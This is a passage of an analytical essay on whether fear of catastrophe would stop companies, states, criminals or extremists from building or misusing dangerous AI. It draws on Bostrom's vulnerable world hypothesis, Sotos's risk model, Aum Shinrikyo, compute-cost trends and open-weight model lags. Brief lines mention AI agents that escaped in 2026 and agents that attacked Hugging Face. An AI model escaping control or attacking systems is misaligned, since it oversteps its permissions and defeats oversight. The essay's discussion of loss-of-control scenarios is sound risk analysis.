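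A trailing company or state may accept that the danger is real and still see a general halt as its only chance to catch up. It may also suspect that the leaders will start again as soon as it stops. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom illustrates this pressure with a hypothetical Manhattan Project in which the physicists found a 1% chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that a 1% risk would not deter Hitler. An actor in this position still fears death, and a high enough risk would stop it.

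The same fear can be a reason to proceed for a ruler who might not survive the fall of his regime. Suppose he thinks his enemies have a 50% chance of overthrowing and killing him. An advanced AI would make him safe from them but carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, so building it raises his chance of survival from 50% to 80%. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and rebels killed him eight years later. North Korean officials have cited his case as a reason to keep their own weapons.

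Even a brutal ruler may fear a disaster that would spare nobody. Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. Speer's memories of Hitler are not the most reliable evidence, but if he was right, self-interest helped restrain a ruler few people would have expected it to.

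Criminals who want money have no reason to build something that would kill them, but they may take large risks with other people's lives. Hackers have already disabled city services to extort payment. An extortionist needs his victims to believe his threat, so he may have to prepare an attack he hopes never to carry out, and the preparations could go wrong.

The self-interest argument relies on actors wanting to survive. Only someone who is willing to die, wants most people dead, or would welcome the replacement of humanity by machines lacks that interest. The other four kinds of actor all want to survive, but any of them might still proceed.

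### Building a dangerous system and misusing a safe one

Shah and LeCun were talking about developers who might build a system that nobody can control, which would endanger the developers along with everyone else. But a person who misuses a system that still obeys its user chooses the victims and can try to leave himself out. A gang that used AI to shut down hospitals in a distant country would suffer very little of the harm. The attacker would be at serious risk only if the damage spread beyond his control, as an infectious disease might. So premise 1, that the actor shares in the harm, is much weaker for misuse than for loss of control.

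People who don't believe in the danger, states that are behind in AI, and rulers who fear losing power are the most likely to build a dangerous system. Criminals and people who want mass death are more likely to misuse a system that somebody else has built, because this takes far fewer resources. A halt to development would leave existing systems in place, so it would restrain builders more than misusers.

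### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Cities would not last long in such a world, even if nearly everyone were horrified by the idea of using a bomb. Real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew it beforehand.

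Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features.

1. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
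3. People and states have a wide variety of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Either would be a smaller disaster than the loss of most of humanity. He doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

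He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Where the danger comes from | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives |
| Type-2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight harm | Much worse global warming |
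| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The trailing company or state and the threatened ruler both fit Type-2a. Bostrom's example is an AI developer who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Criminals and people who want mass death fit Type-1, and Bostrom lists extortion among the motives for destroying a city.

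The honest disbeliever is harder to classify, because Type-0 covers mistakes that people would make even if they all decided together. If one developer is wrong and the rest know better, the problem is that they can't stop him, and Bostrom discusses that case only in a note on the unilateralist's curse. None of the five is a Type-2b danger on its own, but thousands of firms that each gave AI systems slightly too much freedom might be.

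Type-1 and Type-2a dangers depend differently on how many people are able to cause a catastrophe. If only one in a million people would launch a nuclear attack given the means, the danger would be small in a world with a handful of nuclear powers, but disastrous if everybody had the means. Bostrom calls the people who would launch such an attack the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

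Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause a disaster would lower the risk of a Type-1 disaster by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one willing person or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely to contain the threshold. Halving a number moves it by only about three-tenths of a tenfold step, so if the range spans three to six steps, halving makes the difference in only 5% to 10% of cases. Changing minds is more promising where a few states hold all the power. Bostrom says a standoff that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

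Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the group of people who would proceed anyway is not fixed. He thinks totalitarian rule helps produce such people, and names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the general point is sound, since people develop apocalyptic motives during their lives and governments can make this more or less common.

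### How quickly small chances add up

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a simple way to estimate how long a world with a Type-1 vulnerability would last. Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He suggests that civilizations destroy themselves with biotechnology before they can spread to other planets.

The model has two quantities. E is the number of actors who have the means to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them will use it in a given year. The probability that nobody has done so after y years is

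C = (1 − P)ᴱʸ.

The chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 0.7/(E × P) years. The table applies this formula to four cases. A group of ten actors might consist of governments or large companies under strong pressure to proceed, so the table uses a much higher chance of acting for each of them.

| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each one acts | Chance that somebody acts within a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
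|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 69 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 16% | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% | 8 months |

The figure of 180,000 comes from Sotos's attempt to count the people with relevant training. He searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found about 1.56 million authors, of whom nearly 180,000 had written five or more. He admits that far fewer people were engineering organisms. In his main example, he assumes 10,000 capable actors, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of causing disaster, which gives a 1% chance of disaster within ten years.

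The number of capable actors matters even more if it is growing. With 10,000 actors at first and a one-in-a-million chance each per year, growth of 10% a year would bring the 50% point forward from 69 years to 21. If the number of actors doubled every year, it would arrive in less than six years.

Nobody has measured P, and one in a million is only a round number. If P is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the chance that one of a million actors ends civilization within a year is 43% instead of 63%. Each year that civilization survives would then be evidence that P is zero.

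The model also treats actors as independent, which they would not be. A dramatic attack might inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects, or it might frighten governments into preventing the next one. Sotos would count AI systems among the actors if they had the means themselves, but a million copies of one model might all make the same choice.

Sotos's third assumption is that an attack always succeeds once someone triggers it. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a million actors would produce the same 1% yearly risk as 10,000 whose attempts always succeeded. People would also see about a hundred failed attempts for every success and would presumably respond to them, an effect Sotos leaves out.

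### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the intention to kill large numbers of people. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, with help from important insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek describes their findings on the cult's biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

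The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. He later said that it was inevitable but that they alone would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Asahara's followers wanted to survive, as people ordinarily do, but this did not stop them from trying to bring about mass death, because they believed that only other people would be harmed.

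The cult could spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. In 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone can tell, these releases harmed nobody. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and did not get sick. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

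The cult was more successful with nerve gas. Its two sarin attacks, the second on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The attacks fell far short of the apocalypse that Asahara wanted.

Bleek blames the biological failures partly on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from books. The rest was due to bungling, as members quickly lost interest in projects and paid little attention to technical problems. They also researched earthquake machines and bought land in Australia, where they hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons.

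Aum would not have counted as a capable actor in Sotos's model, because E includes only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it. Its failure is therefore evidence that E was small in the 1990s, but not that P is small, since the cult kept trying for years.

The authorities also missed several chances to stop it. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept, and that a failed attack may be a sign of a more successful one to come.

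### He Jiankui

The biophysicist He Jiankui had no wish to hurt anyone. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Many other laboratories had the skills to do it, and as far as anyone knows, all of them had held back.

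He seems to have expected praise. Instead, other scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American researchers had known or suspected what he was planning. At least one urged him not to do it, but none of them made it public in time.

His case resembles that of the honest disbeliever, except that he was also ambitious. It suggests that actors with ordinary motives may break a norm far more often than people who want mass death would. If 1,000 laboratories could have edited an embryo and brought about a birth throughout the previous five years, his was one breach in 5,000 laboratory-years, or a yearly rate of 1 in 5,000 per laboratory. That is 200 times the rate in the table for large groups. The number of laboratories is a guess, and a single case is a poor basis for any rate. People are also more willing to take a risk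 with a few children, whom they believe they are helping, than with all of humanity.

The norm against editing embryos survived after He Jiankui broke it. His punishment may have discouraged others, and the harm was limited to the children and their families. The harm from an AI catastrophe would not be limited in this way, and there might be nobody left to punish the offender.

### Whether people with the will have the skill

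Sceptics argue that people who want to cause mass death rarely know how. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a group with Aum's resources, dedication and motivation could not produce a biological weapon capable of mass killing, doing so must be very difficult. A person who can complete years of scientific training and work well in a team also usually has a career, colleagues and a future to lose. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts more generally that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and worries about relying too heavily on government to prevent this.

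This view fits most of the record. Bleek knows of only one other attempt by anyone outside a government to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. But the letters are the best counterexample. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself before trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a skilled and trusted person wanted to carry out an attack only after he had the means. Screening people when they join a laboratory would not reliably catch someone like that.

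Attackers with both the will and the skill to cause mass death may also be rare only temporarily. Suppose that one person in a million has the will, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two are independent. Among eight billion people, there is only about an 8% chance that anyone has both. If technology gave the skill to one person in 1,000, about eight people would have both. Sceptics believe that skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death. If they were ten times less likely, the expected number would fall from eight to 0.8, but there would still be a 55% chance that at least one person had both.

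## What a lone actor would need, and how fast the requirement falls

In Sotos's model, the danger depends on how many actors have the means to cause a disaster. Very few can build a frontier AI system, which requires huge numbers of chips, the electricity to run them, a great deal of money, skilled staff, good data, and methods that competitors keep partly secret.

### Building at the frontier today

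Chips and electricity are the hardest of these to obtain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, lists the site Amazon and Anthropic share at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's AI company, could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene could draw 824. Microsoft is building one that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of the biggest sites in the tens of billions of dollars.

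Companies divide these sites among many jobs, so a single training run needs only part of a site. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of how many arithmetic operations it took to train four models. The last two columns assume that an H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Released | Operations | H100 chips needed for a year | Rent |
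|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | $700 million |
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5,200 | $92 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 330 | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 460 | $8 million |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the same data give none for the leading American models of 2026.

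A rich criminal group could raise $8 million, but that would pay only for the final training run. Developers spend most of their compute (processing power) on experiments to work out what to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with modest budgets, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as both combined.

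Staff and data are expensive too. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Methods are the easiest input to copy. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first.

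Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. So only a few American companies can build at the frontier today. The American government could presumably do so by directing one of them or taking it over, and China's might manage it by pooling the chips of its leading companies. No criminal group could, and neither could a private individual acting alone. A very rich person can get there by founding a company, as Musk did, but he needed investors, a large staff and some of the biggest data centres in the world, so nobody could have overlooked the project.

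Today, therefore, only a few companies and one or two governments could proceed alone. The claim that any one actor could do so is false if it means anyone at all, but these few are still enough to defeat premise 6.

### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute. Less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than it on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines the results of many tests. Kimi K2.5's developer had used about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which made it easier to match with less compute, but Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute.

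If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln 100 / ln r years to fall a hundredfold. The table uses this relationship to show how many years would pass before a capability that now requires a $700 million training run could be reached on a smaller budget, assuming chip prices don't fall.

| Budget for the final run | Fall of 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
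|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| $7 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $70,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. It counts only pretraining, so it leaves out improvements in how developers refine a model afterwards.

The middle rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Shah, who made the case for expecting developers to be careful, is one of the co-authors. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to the number of operations used in training, F:

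C = k × ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which imply values of 5, 4 and 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, which would mean no fall, to 50. When they looked at the models with the best software instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

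The fastest rate in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it. This rate is more relevant to a lone actor, who would be following other developers. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line fell by a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. At that higher rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in just over a year.

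Individual trend lines ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and some rested on only two models. In the comments on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable and suspected that a couple of wasteful models had inflated the result. When the researcher removed them, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one recent level of performance to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

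MIRI's researcher estimated that the requirement falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Across that range, a hundredfold fall would take between ten months and almost seven years. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, and its newsletter describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Together, the estimates support only the conclusion that the requirement is probably falling by several times a year.

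Catching up is quick partly because a developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. The benefit shrinks as the new model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model answered 71.5% of questions correctly on a hard science test. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

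A small actor may also gain less from better methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the most important innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In its experiments, modern language models needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If that trend continued up to a run of 10²³ operations, they would need more than 20,000 times less. But such a run is about 100,000 times larger than the largest experiment, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged the effect of scale to be negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, people limited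 to small computers might find methods that work well on them.

These rates all come from years when the leading labs were working as fast as they could. If those labs stopped, nobody would be training stronger models to distil, and far fewer people would be running large experiments. The requirement would probably keep falling, because many of the methods are public, but more slowly than in the table.

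### Models that anyone can download

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system can use one that someone else trained. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months by a stricter test. The gap in capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

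Open-weight models lag by a similar amount on hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February. It got as far as a Claude model from November 2025 in a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost around $46. The open-weight models' safeguards did not seriously hinder the testers. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months.

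For misuse, then, the relevant delay may be months instead of the years in the table above. If a closed model reached a given level of danger, a downloadable one would probably reach it within a year. The downloadable model might run without a data centre, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two, presumably because open-weight developers tune their models to those tests. Closed labs also withhold some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't measure the full gap.

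A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far apart two models are when progress comes in jumps. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the leap in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Readers can't infer the lag in biology from the lag in hacking either.

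The lag also depends on whether developers publish their weights. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and has since backed away, while several Chinese companies moved towards openness after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. If every leading developer kept its weights private, the lag would grow. But this is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one developer who thinks a model is safe to publish can give it to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies if that developer was wrong.

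### Stolen models

A thief who copied a closed lab's weights would avoid the cost of training and the lag. He would need only enough chips to run the model, and he could remove its safeguards. If he posted the weights online, everyone else could do the same.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways an attacker might get hold of a model and described five levels of protection. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The report concluded that the fifth level was not yet possible and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

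Anthropic's disclosures fit that picture. The stronger security it introduced in May 2025 was meant to keep out most criminals and other attackers without state backing, but the company did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated states. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model partly to protect the weights, which suggests it still wasn't satisfied with its security. After the escapes of 2026, a lab may also have to guard its weights against its own agents.

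Theft therefore probably helps states more than criminals, at least for now. A state could run many copies of a stolen model and has engineers who could improve it. A gang might manage a few copies, and its model would fall further behind with each new release. But a general halt would change this. If nobody released anything better, a stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, which would make it a more attractive target. (The labs would also have more time to secure it.)

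### A fixed danger and a moving one

Cheaper training helps the leading labs as well as everyone behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more actors can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, where every actor can reach a higher capability on the same budget. By the time a small developer can train a model with a dangerous ability, the largest developer has had that ability for a while and has moved on to more capable models.

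Whether this makes the world safer depends on what makes a system dangerous. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. An AI that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon can still do so however good other systems become. As training gets cheaper and developers publish weights, more people can use such an AI, so the number of capable actors in Sotos's model keeps rising.

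Other dangers depend on an AI being stronger than all others. An AI that could overpower every other system when it was built might be fairly harmless two years later, when governments and companies had stronger ones. An actor with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would never be the first to build an AI that strong.

If this small actor and the leaders both become six times more efficient each year, he is about 2.6 years behind them. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, he reaches that level about 2.6 years after they do. The leaders can't prevent this by racing further ahead, and can only use the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines. If the dangerous level rises with the frontier, he stays about 2.6 years behind it indefinitely.

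If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, leaders who halt just short of it avoid crossing it themselves and probably delay everyone else, since their research no longer helps others catch up. But if the danger comes from having the strongest system, a halt also lets the small actor gain on the leaders for as long as it lasts. After about 2.6 years, or somewhat longer if progress in efficiency slows, he could draw level and then overtake them, which would put the danger within his reach. So a halt can safely last only as long as the leaders' advantage over anyone who ignores it, unless someone can stop him from using the compute.

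With a fixed danger, the actors to worry about are the large and growing number of people who could misuse a system someone else built, while with a moving danger they are the few companies and states with enough compute to compete at the frontier, most of which are already well known.

Real dangers don't fit neatly into either category. Biological weapons are close to a fixed danger, because AI doesn't make human bodies more resistant to disease, although it may help to produce better vaccines. Hacking is closer to a moving danger, since defenders can use stronger AI to find and repair flaws first, but a hospital that never updates its software stays vulnerable. Loss of control could be either kind. The danger is fixed if any system above a certain level of capability could defeat all human opposition, but lies mainly at the frontier if other AI systems could contain it. Nobody knows which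 is true, and the answer largely determines whether a small developer who ignored a halt could one day cause the catastrophe that the leaders had stopped development to avoid.

### What still holds small actors back

Defenders normally have stronger systems than small attackers. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

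Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

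There is evidence for the critic's view. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had found the flaws first, but they published the fixes before delivering them to users, which showed attackers where to look. Stronger AI helps defenders only as fast as they can install the fixes it produces.

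The concentration of chips is a firmer obstacle, at least to building a model. Most of the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, and Chinese developers struggle with export controls and a weaker chip industry at home. The frontier also keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. An actor with a fixed budget would fall further behind in compute, even as he gained access to abilities that were once beyond him. Concentration does much less to stop someone from running a model he has downloaded.

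Small actors may also be unable to turn an AI's advice into a weapon, though an AI might supply some of the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment had failed. But those tests measured the models' knowledge, not how much a beginner could do with a model's help.

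Trials with real beginners have given less alarming results. In the main one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks over the summer of 2025. About 5% of those who could use AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so the trial can't rule out either a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

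AI seems to help more with planning than with laboratory work. In a small trial Anthropic ran in 2025, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who used only the internet. An earlier RAND study, with weaker models, had found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. An attacker with a better plan would still have to carry it out in a laboratory.

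These results are reassuring about the AI of mid-2025, which most people could use only through companies that monitored their activity. By April 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any model available when the laboratory trial began. People can now run an AI at least as capable as the one those beginners used, without a company monitoring them. No comparable laboratory trial has tested how much the newer models help.

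## What could bind an actor who does not want to stop

Fear of death will not restrain everyone who could build or misuse a dangerous AI system, so others would have to change what the remaining people want or can do. Most proposals fix one of the earlier premises in the self-interest argument. For example, a penalty for recklessness makes the gamble worse for the leader (premise 2). But premise 6, that every capable actor would hold back, fails because some people refuse, and only a measure that works without their consent can restrain them.

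### Changing what the winner gains

In Tan's model of a race, the loss from ruin cancels out because it falls equally on the player who deploys and the one who waits. Tan therefore proposes a penalty that falls only on the deployer. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before launching, and would forfeit it for launching without an independent safety certificate. The penalty can't depend on the catastrophe happening, since nobody would be left to collect it.

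If the liability is K, a player races once the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − p) × K) / p.

In the earlier example, deploying costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and ruin would cost each player 1,000. With no liability, a player races for any prize above 12.5. A liability of 100 raises this threshold to 37.5, and a liability of 2,000 raises it to 512.5, the prize at which the two players together break even. Under Tan's rule, the deployer should therefore be liable for 2D, the combined loss to both players.

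Nobody could deposit that much. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of Americans alone worth $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's annual output. Tan accepts that the full sum is impossible and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive, where a regulator can estimate the damage. Smaller deposits would still discourage some launches.

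In Tan's formula, the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the scheme he describes, the developer would lose the deposit after any uncertified launch. A certain loss is a stronger deterrent. In the example, a deposit of 400 that the developer was sure to lose would have the same effect as a liability of 2,000 with a 20% chance of coming due. It would also work better on a developer who sincerely doubts the danger, because he would give little weight to a penalty for a disaster he doesn't expect.

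Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits of advanced AI. The player who comes second would need a share of at least

(1 − p) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − p) × D).

In the example this is 200/410, or 49%. The split has to be nearly equal because smaller shares do surprisingly little.

| Share for the player who comes second | Prize at which a player races |
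|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 |
| 49% | 625 |

A promise to share is also hard to believe. Tan assumes the winner becomes too powerful for anyone to punish, so the winner could break the promise, and the loser would know this in advance. The promise is more credible if the prize is mostly money and the courts still work, but that race would be much milder than the one Tan describes.

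Sharing could still win over a trailing state that accepts the danger and fears being left with nothing. It would also calm the leader's rivals, so stopping would be more likely to protect him (premise 4). Tan thinks sharing would also make monitoring safer, because a player who could see he was about to lose would have less reason to rush out an unsafe system.

Neither remedy works on an actor who defies the law. A regulator can demand a deposit only from a company it can shut down, and no regulator has that power over a major state. A criminal gang would not pay, and a person who wants mass death has no interest in half the profits.

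### The rules in force by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

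The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It sets no penalty and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose an undemanding auditor.

The signatories met officials on 3 December to set their first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

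Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

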